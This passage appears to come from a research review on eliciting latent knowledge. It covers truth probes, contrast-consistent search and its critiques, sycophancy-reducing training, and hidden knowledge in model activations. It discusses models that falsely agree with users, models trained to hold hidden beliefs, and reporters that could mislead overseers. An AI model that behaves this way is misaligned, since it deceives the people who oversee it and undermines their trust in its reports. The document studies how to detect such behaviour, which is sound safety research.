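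*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves a simple case of the idea that weak labels only have to point at knowledge the student already has. The proof covers a two-layer network whose pretraining has narrowed each task down to a small set of directions among its inputs, without identifying the right one. Labels from a weak model are enough to find it, and the number of examples needed depends on the size of that set, not on the total number of inputs. The network also keeps what it knows about other tasks. But the weak model's own error limits the guaranteed precision, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student will know the target better than its teacher does.

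Discarding bad labels is a practical way to lose fewer answers to them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict, from the weak model's activations, whether that model's label is correct. They fit this network on questions with known answers, then use it to choose which labels to keep in other question sets. In one case, the weak model had 1 billion parameters and an accuracy of 43.1%, and the student had 13 billion parameters.

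| Training of the student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Weak labels, chosen at random | 74.7% |
| Weak labels, chosen by the trust function | 80.9% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained student's score, so the chosen labels recover (80.9 − 73.8) / (81.2 − 73.8), or 96% of the possible gain, and random labels recover 12%. The 2023 formula, which measures from the supervisor's score, would give 83% for random labels and 81% for the untrained student. A high score on the older measure can therefore mostly reflect how good the student already was, so the newer measure is the better guide to what the labels contributed.

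The trust function worked on new question sets in the same format but got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. It also can't be applied directly to human supervisors, because nobody can record their activations. Developers would need some other sign of when a person's label is reliable, and they would have to learn it from questions with known answers.

### Asking for a stricter evaluator

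Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, keep the flawed feedback but tell the model how flawed that feedback is. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator who will judge the answer. When people later use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any described in training. If the model has learned to fit its answers to the evaluator, it should now fit them to the better one.

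Harris and colleagues tried this in two small experiments. In the first, they trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on politically slanted articles, each labelled on a scale from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. When later asked for unbiased writing, the model was even-handed in 64.8% of cases. Models trained on the same articles without labels, or with the labels shuffled, scored about 50%. The original model scored 82.0% before it saw any slanted articles, so the labels only partly offset the effect of training on them. Harris and colleagues treat the figures as a rough indication because a Claude model did the grading and a closely related one had written the training articles.

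The second experiment is closer to the ELK problem. A user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters classified it as correct or incorrect. When the answer was wrong, the reward was 1 for classifying it as incorrect and s for classifying it as correct, where s is the evaluator's suggestibility. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator with no suggestibility, stricter than any in training.

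| Training | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| With shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| With correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The last row averages nine training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Six learned to respond to the label, and three stayed as sycophantic as before.

The method resembles the numbered judges from ARC's contest. ARC worried that a model might do something useless for a judge it had not seen in training, which didn't happen in six of the nine runs. But the reward rule makes this an easy case. Whenever s was below 1, correcting the user earned more reward than agreeing, so the model had already been trained to answer honestly for the stricter training evaluators, and the test only required it to continue in the same direction. On a question beyond human competence, no evaluator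 in training would have rewarded the true answer over the human one. The model would have to infer what a better judge would say from differences between judges who were all wrong.

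## The doubt that a model has knowledge of its own to find

Searching a model's activations and training it on checkable questions both depend on the model having an estimate of the truth separate from its estimate of what people would say. A sceptic can deny that it has one and still think the model very capable. Training rewards a language model for predicting text that people wrote, and a good enough representation of those people may be all it needs to do that.

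### The most accurate authors

In the discussion of Burns's 2022 post, a commenter wondered how much pressure there would be on a language model to represent truth rather than whatever fits the worldview of the best, generally accurate authors. A feature that represented what fits this worldview would be much better than a copy of popular opinion. It would mark the superstition about broken mirrors as false, and it could cover new questions by predicting what careful people would conclude. But it could not detect mistakes that all careful people share, which the commenter called "sacred cows".

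Before 1930, most geologists rejected the idea that continents move, although the evidence from matching coastlines and fossils was already in print. In a model trained only on text from that time, a feature for truth might have marked the idea as probably true because of that evidence, while a feature for the best authors' view would have marked it as false with some confidence.

Such a feature could pass the confidence test, much like the expert simulator and the human-style reporter. But ARC's counterexamples assume that the predictor knows something the bad reporter leaves out. If the commenter is right, the accurate authors' view may be the best estimate in the model, leaving no truer one for a search to find.

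Burns replied that this was probably right by default in many settings. But he thought knowing the truth would improve predictions in some of them, such as his imagined prompt containing questions that no person can answer, each with its correct answer, and he suspected this would be enough. Reports of measurements look like another such setting. An experiment's result depends on the world, so knowing the author's opinions is not enough to predict it. It is less clear that such settings would give the model one general estimate of truth instead of many separate tricks.

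Recent evidence shows that a probe can easily fail to separate truth from an author's point of view. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. They collected 8,916 responses and tried eight existing lie-detection probes on them. Many of the probes failed, particularly at telling correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. The probes may have learned some other property that went together with truth in their training data, so their failure doesn't show that the models had lost track of the truth.

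### Knowledge that sentences do not reach

A model could know more than its authors without representing sentences as true or false. Game-playing programs are the clearest example. A Go program estimates who will win from a given position, and a person can translate that number into "Black is winning". But its training doesn't require it to compute a number for "White's mistake was playing in the corner". Its knowledge of such mistakes may be spread over the many numbers that guide its moves. CCS could not be used on the program, because the program doesn't read sentences with "yes" and "no" at the end.

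Christiano told Burns that this difficulty concerned him most, especially for systems with no training on human text to anchor their beliefs to human language. He wanted to know whether methods like CCS could work on a Go program, and Burns said he was working on that type of question.

Language models do read sentences, but parts of them could have the same problem. Suppose developers further train a language model to design proteins, rewarding it whenever a design works in the laboratory. The model might use its new skill when it writes out a protein sequence but not when it reads "This protein folds into a ring". A probe would then find only the estimate based on human text, which might be near 50/50, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't know.

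### What the probes were reading

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested whether two methods of reading a model's beliefs still worked on statements containing the word "not". They used Meta's LLaMA 30B model.

The first method, by Azaria and Mitchell, trains a probe on statements labelled true or false. The probe on the model's last layer was right 82.6% of the time on scientific facts, a topic left out of its training. But when the statements were negated, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to 40.8%, and probes on two earlier layers reached only 37.3%. Scores this far below 50% suggest that the probes often classified a sentence the same way with and without the "not". Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts to the training data, along with 550 labelled negations about companies. Accuracy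 on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

The second method was CCS, which they ran on pairs of a statement and its negation. The loss was low, as it should be, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%, under a scoring rule that cannot give less than 50%. On the last layer, the probe gave plain sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had mostly learned to spot the negation. Normalization is supposed to prevent this. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better version of it might work, but they doubt that the basic approach can succeed.

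Their main reason is that consistency is too easy to satisfy. For any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1.

So "true and commonly believed" obeys the rules of probability just as "true" does. Labels don't distinguish the two either, because researchers can label only well-settled statements, and nearly all the true ones are also commonly believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists.

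Questions beyond human competence remove some of these rival features. Neither answer is commonly believed or easy to verify online, so a feature that tracks either property is near 0 for both answers, which CCS penalises. A feature for what the most accurate authors would conclude can remain, because it may still favour one answer.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that even an accurate probe may not be reading a belief. They imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing an uncle's advice, because the uncle is always wrong. All the information in the forecasts comes from the uncle, but he believes the opposite of what they predict and invests accordingly. A probe could likewise combine a model's activations into a correct verdict that the model never forms. They therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Harding for a pattern of activations to represent a property.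 The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern in its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong.

Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. Other writers had argued that a system that only predicts words can't have any, and Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for having descendants, and people still came to track the truth about many things because it helped them do that. Whether tracking the truth also helps a language model enough for it to do so is an empirical question.

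### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four requirements for treating an internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They argue that accuracy or coherence alone is too weak. A state can meet each requirement fully or partly. Confidence is not one of the four, so a feature that does best on the confidence test still has to be checked against all of them.

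*Accuracy* means that the feature is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Researchers can check this on settled questions, but not on the ones used in the confidence test. A footnote in Herrmann and Levinstein suggests it would be useful to include claims the model could not reasonably be sure of, such as that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. If the winning feature gives that claim a probability of 0.95, its confidence on the other questions doesn't mean much either.

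*Coherence* requires more than CCS tests for. A feature should give the same reading when a sentence is reworded, and it should treat combined statements consistently, never rating "A and B" as more probable than A. Researchers can run these checks on the hard questions because the checks don't require knowing the answers. They would catch a probe that responds to wording, but not a reporter that describes a consistent but false world.

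*Uniformity* means that one way of reading the feature works for every subject. A feature fails this requirement if "true" is at one end of the scale for geography and at the other for arithmetic. The confidence test depends heavily on uniformity because researchers would have to set each feature's direction and scale using easy questions, then rely on the same settings for hard ones.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used fifty labelled questions from a test to compute a direction, the average difference between a model's activations on right and wrong answers. They did this for science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA, in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The similarity between directions from different tests never exceeded 0.31 and was mostly below 0.17, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. In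 the three smallest models, the direction from science questions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 percentage points over the baseline, compared with 38 to 45 points for a direction fitted to TruthfulQA itself. If two sets of questions that people can answer need different directions, it is risky to assume that questions nobody can answer will share a direction with either set.

*Use* means that the feature affects what the model writes. Researchers can test this by changing the feature and checking whether the output changes. This test could mislead on questions beyond human competence, the case that matters most here. A model that imitates people will answer "nobody knows" whatever its own estimate is, so changing the estimate may have no effect. Burns's imagined prompt suggests a better test, in which the text seems to come from a source that gets such questions right. Reversing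 a real belief should then reverse the model's answer, while reversing a quantity that only the probe had put together, like the nephew's forecasts, should make no difference.

### Whether activations hold more than outputs

If a model has knowledge that it doesn't express, its activations should predict correct answers better than its outputs do. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product makers, record labels and book authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. If the correct answer was not among them, they added it.

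They define knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks the answers:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores above the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

The external scores come from the model's output. They include the probability that the model generates the answer and the probability that it outputs "True" when asked if the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe that Gekhman and colleagues trained on labelled answers to other questions. A model has *hidden knowledge* if K is clearly higher for the internal score than for every external one.

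One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table gives the scores from Gemma 2, a Google model.

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
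| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

On average, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

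This is good evidence of hidden knowledge in the sense of ranking, but the confidence test needs a feature that is both confident and right. In the example, the probe puts all six answers in the right order, yet it gives "Volvo", a correct answer, a probability of only 0.080. Treated as a verdict, that would mean judging the answer false with a confidence of 0.84. So a model can have perfect knowledge by this definition without supplying the feature the test needs.

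Other researchers found that much apparently hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logic problems that asked whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered "YES" every time, so it was right on exactly half. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the gap between the model's probabilities for "YES" and "NO", which was smaller for invalid conclusions, also separated them, with a score of 0.89. Requiring a larger gap to count an answer as "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and adding four worked examples to the prompt did about as well. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities was only 0.008.

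A badly placed cut-off can't explain the result in *Inside-Out*, because moving it doesn't change the order of the answers and so leaves K the same. A greater threat is Villuri and colleagues' finding that, when models wrote their own answers, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness on new kinds of question at least as well as probes did. Some of the advantage that Gekhman and colleagues measured could therefore come from what right answers tend to look like. Still, the knowledge is not always in the output. When the task was to track an ant's moves over a grid, and the paths were short enough for the model to follow in part, the probe scored 0.70 and the output probabilities 0.59.

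Armstrong and colleagues report a much larger advantage for activations. Scoring answers by a direction in the activations beat scoring them by the model's output by up to 32 percentage points on factual tests and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. But the output score was the probability of each answer's words following the question, so the model never saw the options side by side. The same models might have done better with an ordinary multiple-choice prompt, so part of the advantage may come from a poor way of asking. The direction also didn't help when a model wrote its own answers to trivia questions. Using it to choose among five written answers gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the change of format.

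The gain was largest on TruthfulQA, where popular belief differs from the truth and we would therefore most expect a model's output to differ from its activations. But the direction came from fifty labelled questions in the same test. Armstrong and colleagues describe it as separating calibrated answers from overconfident ones, so it may respond to a cautious tone.

Several other comparisons found small gains. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to signals from the output improved error detection by 0.002 to 0.060, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a gain of at most about 3 percentage points. Its proposed explanation is that a model's activations must contain the model's own decision about whether to refuse a question, but need not represent whether an answer is correct,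 because that also depends on the world.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. On standard tests, a probe trained on the model's own activations did no better than one trained on another model's. But they suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right, which would hide any private knowledge.

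*Revealing economic facts* (2025) provides more evidence of hidden knowledge. A linear model fitted to a language model's activations with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before answering.

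These studies make it likely that a model's activations sometimes contain more information than its written answers, but often little more than its output probabilities. They don't settle the dispute with the sceptics, because people knew the answers to all the questions. A model could have learned those answers from accurate authors, and a good representation of what those authors know would give the same results as a representation of truth.

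Researchers can also train a second language model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions in ordinary language about the first model's activations, instead of fitting a probe to one property. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this on a model trained to give hints about the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle named the word. Such an answer is hard to tell from a good guess. As *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains, an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. It can also draw on its own general knowledge. Researchers can check the answer when it is a secret word, but not when the question is beyond human competence. They could still put the same question to a copy of the oracle that is given only the text. If the copy gives the same answer with the same confidence, the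 activations have added nothing detectable. A different answer would not prove that the first model knows the answer, because the oracle is a reporter in the sense of the ELK problem, and nobody can train it on correct answers to such questions.

### What the confidence test needs from "belief"

Burns wrote that he had no strong philosophical commitments about honesty or truth, and cared mainly whether people could safely act as though the outputs were true. On this view, the model needn't have much of what "belief" implies in people, such as consciousness, desires or an intention to communicate. Its estimate needn't be hidden either, because if the output probabilities contain it, researchers can compare candidate estimates taken from them.

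But the model does have to form an estimate when it reads the sentence. A Go program would not supply one, nor would a skill with proteins that the model doesn't use as it reads. The estimate also has to come in degrees, whereas a CCS probe, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, can at best show which way a model leans. And researchers have to be able to read the estimate the same way on settled and unsettled questions.

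Detectors may fail to identify a belief even when researchers know that the model holds it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and confirmed the beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities had worked better on larger models told to lie, but they did much worse on these 13. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

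Whether the estimate must also go beyond the most accurate authors depends on its use. If people want to know whether a mathematical conjecture is true, a feature that represents what the best mathematicians would conclude after a thousand years of work would do nearly as well as one that represents truth. But a feature of this kind would be useless for finding out whether the diamond is still in the vault after an attack that no human concept describes, and people would have no warning, because its answer could have just as high a confidence.

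## First point of dispute: how many features in a model look like truth

Burns's plan works only if the search produces a short list of candidates that includes the model's own belief. Burns and colleagues thought that few other features in a language model would be as consistent as truth, and Burns later guessed that one to three yes-or-no choices would remain. Critics replied that the list could be enormous. They also found that the search tends to return the most prominent feature in the activations, which may be unrelated to truth.

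### Counting directions

A commenter on Burns's post thought even a few thousand candidates would be an optimistic estimate. Each set of weights in a linear probe defines a direction in activation space. Suppose a model records every fact on its own axis, with +1 for a statement and −1 for its negation. A probe can then give each axis a positive or negative weight, in any pattern, and still treat every statement and its negation as opposites.

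An example with three true statements is enough to show this. Let statements A, B and C have the activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and let the negation of each have the same activations with the signs flipped. People can check only A and B. The table gives the probability that some possible probes assign to each statement, and each probe's average CCS loss (leaving out normalization).

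| Weights | A | B | C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 3) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| (3, 3, −3) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| (3, −3, 3) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| (−3, −3, −3) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| (3, 3, 0) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.085 |

Eight probes have a weight of 3 or −3 on every axis, and all have the same low loss. Together they give every possible set of answers, so the loss is no evidence about which statements are true. With d axes there are 2^d such probes.

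The example also shows a limit of the confidence test. Labels for A and B rule out all but two of the eight probes, (3, 3, 3) and (3, 3, −3), which give opposite answers about C with equal confidence. The test would correctly reject (3, 3, 0), which behaves like an imitation of a person who doesn't know about C. But it couldn't choose between the other two, so it works only if the search has already excluded confident nonsense.

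The commenter didn't expect real models to store facts this way, and thought a network more likely stores groups of facts, such as the things one political party believes and the other doesn't. When truth later becomes useful, the network could combine the right groups instead of learning a new feature. A few hundred groups would allow 2 to the power of several hundred combinations.

Another commenter objected that a model doesn't have enough parameters for so many features. Today's language models are built on a network design called the transformer. If developers make wider transformers slightly deeper too, the number of parameters grows roughly as d² log d, where d is the width of a layer, and the number of features can't grow faster than that. For a width of 4,096, the limit is about 200 million features, ignoring constant factors. Picking out one of them would take 28 yes-or-no choices,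 compared with 4,096 for one of 2^4096 directions.

The first commenter replied that CCS accepts any direction with a low loss, whether or not the model uses it. This seems right, and it means the two were counting different things. A search limited to features the model uses would have far fewer to consider, but the commenter didn't know what condition would define them. One candidate is Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that changing the feature should change what the model writes.

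Labels cannot separate the candidates that matter most, because those candidates agree on every question people can label. If labels could settle the remaining choices, even thousands of them might be manageable, since a few thousand labelled questions contain a few thousand bits.

Counting probes can also overstate how many features look like truth. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger pointed out that many different linear probes reach high accuracy, so CCS has not found a unique one. But if a model stores one quantity in many places, many different probes will measure it. For the confidence test, two probes are different candidates only if their outputs differ on the hard questions.

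### Any set of answers can have the lowest loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a more general result that doesn't depend on how a model stores facts. Take any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Now define a probe by

p⁺ = h, p⁻ = 1 − h.

The consistency loss is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0. The confidence loss is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. So this probe has the lowest possible loss, although it answers "yes" exactly when the number of letters is even.

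Their second theorem starts from any existing probe and turns its answers into any other set without changing the loss. For each question whose answer has to change, it replaces p with 1 − p on both halves of the contrast pair. (This requires a small correction to the loss so that it treats 0 and 1 alike. In the original version, giving 0.4 to both halves costs less than giving 0.6 to both.)

The theorems show that the loss alone cannot identify truth. Confidence cannot identify it either, because the letter-counting probe assigns full confidence to its answer on every question, including those that nobody can settle. But the theorems don't show that CCS will go wrong in practice. A weighted sum of activations may be unable to count letters, and even if one can, the search may not find it. Farquhar and colleagues state this limit. What CCS finds depends on which features are easiest to reach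 in a real model, which has to be determined by experiment.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran their main tests on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind. They asked it whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. They compared CCS with two standard methods that ignore consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means sorts data into clusters.

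CCS, PCA and k-means all did well on the original reviews. With the added words, their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS runs, some perfectly. The CCS runs differed only in their random starting weights.

A reader of the online summary by Farquhar and colleagues found this result puzzling. Both halves of a contrast pair end in the same extra word, so a probe that simply detected "Banana" would give both the same probability and have a high loss. The explanation that emerged in the discussion is that CCS finds a combination of the extra word and the label:

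| Extra word | Label "positive" | Label "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 |
| Shed | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1, so the loss is zero. Normalization doesn't remove this feature, because it removes only what all the "positive" texts share, and half of them have a 1 here and half have a 0. More normalization wouldn't obviously help, because the feature CCS is supposed to find has the same form. A text is true if it labels a good review "positive" or a bad one "negative".

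Logicians call such a combination an "exclusive or", or XOR. A researcher ran experiments to show that models don't represent useless XORs, and found that they apparently do. A comment on the resulting post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, suggests that "basic" features are more salient (easier for a search to pick up) than "derived" ones like most XORs. Twenty features have over a million XORs of two or more, so a model is unlikely to represent them all strongly. If truth is a basic feature, it might stand out from nearly all of them. In the banana experiment, though, a useless combination stood out more than the answer to the question.

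Real data would not contain such words, so Farquhar and colleagues tried a more natural prompt. It described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each review, which the researchers had chosen at random. CCS and the other methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The effect was weaker in a model further trained to follow instructions, where it was clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

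As Farquhar and colleagues note, the probe may have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the label, rather than what she believed. They avoid this problem in another experiment, where the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism, but did not include her answer for the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS runs gave the wrong answer she would be expected to give, though CCS did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer. Word matching can't explain this result, but the probe might still have detected something simpler than a belief, such as a rule to reverse the answer when the text is about a company.

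The confidence test wouldn't help much against Alice, who has a firm opinion about every review.

Ordinary changes of wording mattered too. On TruthfulQA, the methods did poorly with a plain prompt and better with one that told the model to read each question literally and avoid common myths. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the wording shouldn't matter if the methods detect knowledge. Burns had allowed for some sensitivity to wording, since he expected that a model might need the right prompt before it represented truth. But then researchers have to choose the prompt, and on questions people can't answer, they can't check which prompt gives the most accurate answers.

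CCS and PCA also agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. This suggests that CCS's results come mostly from the contrast pairs and that the consistency loss, which was supposed to single out truth, adds little.

### Other people's beliefs

Burns could reasonably dismiss the banana and shed examples. His hypothesis concerned truth-like features that a model *consistently* represents because they are useful, and a model has no regular use for those words. A participant in the later discussion similarly argued that there may be a manageable number of features as sensible as "true according to Alice", even if there are too many arbitrary combinations to manage.

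Farquhar and colleagues also expect many sensible features that look like truth. A model can predict internet text better if it represents what various political groups, cultures, superstitious people and celebrities believe. A network has room for these features because it can store more features than it has dimensions, by letting their directions overlap slightly. Huben (2022), in *My reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, raised a similar worry about models that are good at playing roles. Huben thought that a model's own knowledge might have a stronger signal than the beliefs of its characters, but wanted an experiment to confirm it.

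These characters don't have to be human or ignorant. When people consider a claim, they often imagine what would follow if they were wrong about it. A very capable model might do the same by representing an agent almost identical to itself but mistaken about that one claim. This agent would know everything else the model knows and be just as confident, so neither a consistency check nor the confidence test would be likely to reject it.

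There is little direct evidence on how many truth-like features models have. Farquhar and colleagues looked for cases where CCS found the beliefs of some group without a prompt that described them. They used statements linked to a political stance through mistaken beliefs, but got only inaccurate and inconsistent probes. They suggested several possible reasons, including a bug and a model too weak to notice the pattern. Most of them still thought their hypothesis was about 90–95% likely to be right, and one put it at 75%. They said they would be more optimistic about methods like CCS if someone showed that models store their own knowledge differently from the knowledge of those they simulate.

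Their experiments also leave part of Burns's plan untested. Burns proposed running the search repeatedly and collecting all the truth-like features, but the researchers mostly used the first result. In the banana experiment, a plot showed that the activations grouped strongly by the added word and more weakly by the review's sentiment. A repeated search might therefore have found both features, though the researchers would still have had to work out which one represented the truth.

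### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a probe can find the truth while a model is answering as someone who gets it wrong. They trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name Bob appeared. Bob's mistakes follow simple rules. For example, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he answers "yes" if it is in the eastern hemisphere.

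They trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models (with up to 12 billion parameters) and twelve sets of questions. They also ranked the questions by difficulty, using the size of the smaller number for addition and, in other sets, how well a series of small models did on the question. They counted the easiest quarter as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.

The most demanding test fitted a probe only to Alice's easy questions and then applied it to Bob's hard ones. This imitates a situation in which people can check the model on easy questions, which it answers truthfully, but must rely on the probe for harder ones, which it answers wrongly. Mallen and colleagues tried seven kinds of linear probe. Five used labels, and the other two were CCS and a form of PCA.

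They scored each probe by how well it ranked true answers above false ones, with 0.5 for chance. The floor was a probe trained to give Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, which scored 0.53 against the truth. The ceiling was a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, which scored 0.87. The best method, a probe fitted to labelled contrast pairs, scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, so it recovered

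(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 76% of the gap,

or 75% with unrounded figures.

| Method | Questions used to fit the probe | Questions in the test | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled contrast pairs | Alice's | Bob's | 89% |
| Labelled contrast pairs | Alice's easy | Bob's hard | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy | Bob's hard | 54% |
| CCS | all, from both | Bob's hard | 15% |
| PCA | Alice's easy | Bob's hard | 54% |
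| PCA | all, from both | Bob's hard | 36% |

So a model can represent the correct answer while giving a wrong one on behalf of a character. Probes on the middle layers usually still tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as on the best layer, measured on the kind of question used to fit the probe. This rule doesn't require labels for the hard questions.

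The results for CCS are mixed. Its probes rarely switched to Bob's answers, as Burns wanted. But Burns had also hoped that a method without labels could gain from being fitted to hard questions too, and CCS did much worse when Mallen and colleagues fitted it to everything. The larger set contained both Bob's prompts and harder questions, so the figures don't show which of the two made CCS worse. CCS was also sensitive to format. On Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% of the gap when all prompts had the same form and none of it when their form varied. Ending each of the varied prompts with the same standard question raised this to 52%. EleutherAI, the research group where Mallen worked, also reports that how well CCS works varies widely across runs, datasets and models.

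This is good evidence that researchers can separate the truth from one simulated speaker whose mistakes they understand, but weaker evidence that they can do so with an unknown number of speakers. Alice was always right, so a probe that reads "what Alice would say" would have scored as well as one that reads the truth. Training had also rewarded the models for correct answers to Alice's hard questions, which made them more likely to represent those answers. Nobody could provide that training on questions beyond human competence, and the most reliable character a model can imitate might still share mistakes with everyone else.

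### When an opinion is easier to find than the truth

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search for distractions with more realistic data and more methods. Besides CCS and PCA, it tested a probe fitted to easy labelled comparisons of numbers and a prompting method in which a model repeatedly labels its own examples. These experiments used Llama 3.1 8B.

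In one task, the methods had to identify which of two solutions to each school maths problem was correct. The researchers then changed one solution, chosen at random, or added a line to the prompt.

| Change | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A character agrees with the solution | falls by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | stays within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | stays within 2 points |

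Canavan and colleagues think that agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. If so, salience matters as well as the number of truth-like features. Any of these changes would allow a perfectly consistent alternative to the truth, but only an opinion did much harm. This fits Burns's intuition that useful features are special, but other people's opinions are also useful to a language model.

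A second task, with no added distraction, used political statements from a fact-checking website. Each was labeled as accurate or not and as leaning left or right, and the two sets of labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning better than the accuracy. When it asked about accuracy, all of them still did, except some combinations of many PCA directions. The probe fitted to number comparisons failed too, so learning from correct labels on an unrelated easy task did not prevent the error.

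The third experiment concerned the balance of right and wrong answers. If every solution is wrong, every "yes" text is false and every "no" text is true, so normalization should remove the difference CCS is meant to detect. The same should happen if every solution is right. Canavan and colleagues explain that this matters in practice because people often want to find rare failures among many ordinary cases.

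The prediction was only half right. CCS and PCA did much worse when all the maths solutions in the set were correct, but when all were incorrect they did about as well as on balanced data, or better. Canavan and colleagues had not expected the second result. Imbalance therefore doesn't always make these methods less accurate, but researchers who don't know the answers to their questions also don't know how balanced their data is, so they can't tell which result to expect.

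### Ways to narrow the list

**More rules of logic.** One commenter on Burns's post wanted to check implications as well as negations. If C in the three-fact example is the statement "A and B are both true", only four of the eight possible sets of answers obey logic, because the answers for A and B determine the answer for C. But with n independent statements, 2^n sets of answers remain no matter how many compound statements the researchers add, because each of those sets describes a world that could exist.

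Such checks should therefore eliminate banana detectors, but not a character with coherent beliefs. Keeping probabilities consistent across many related claims takes an enormous amount of computation, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that even a superhuman system would manage it. So a strict check could also reject the model's own belief in favour of a simpler, more consistent fiction.

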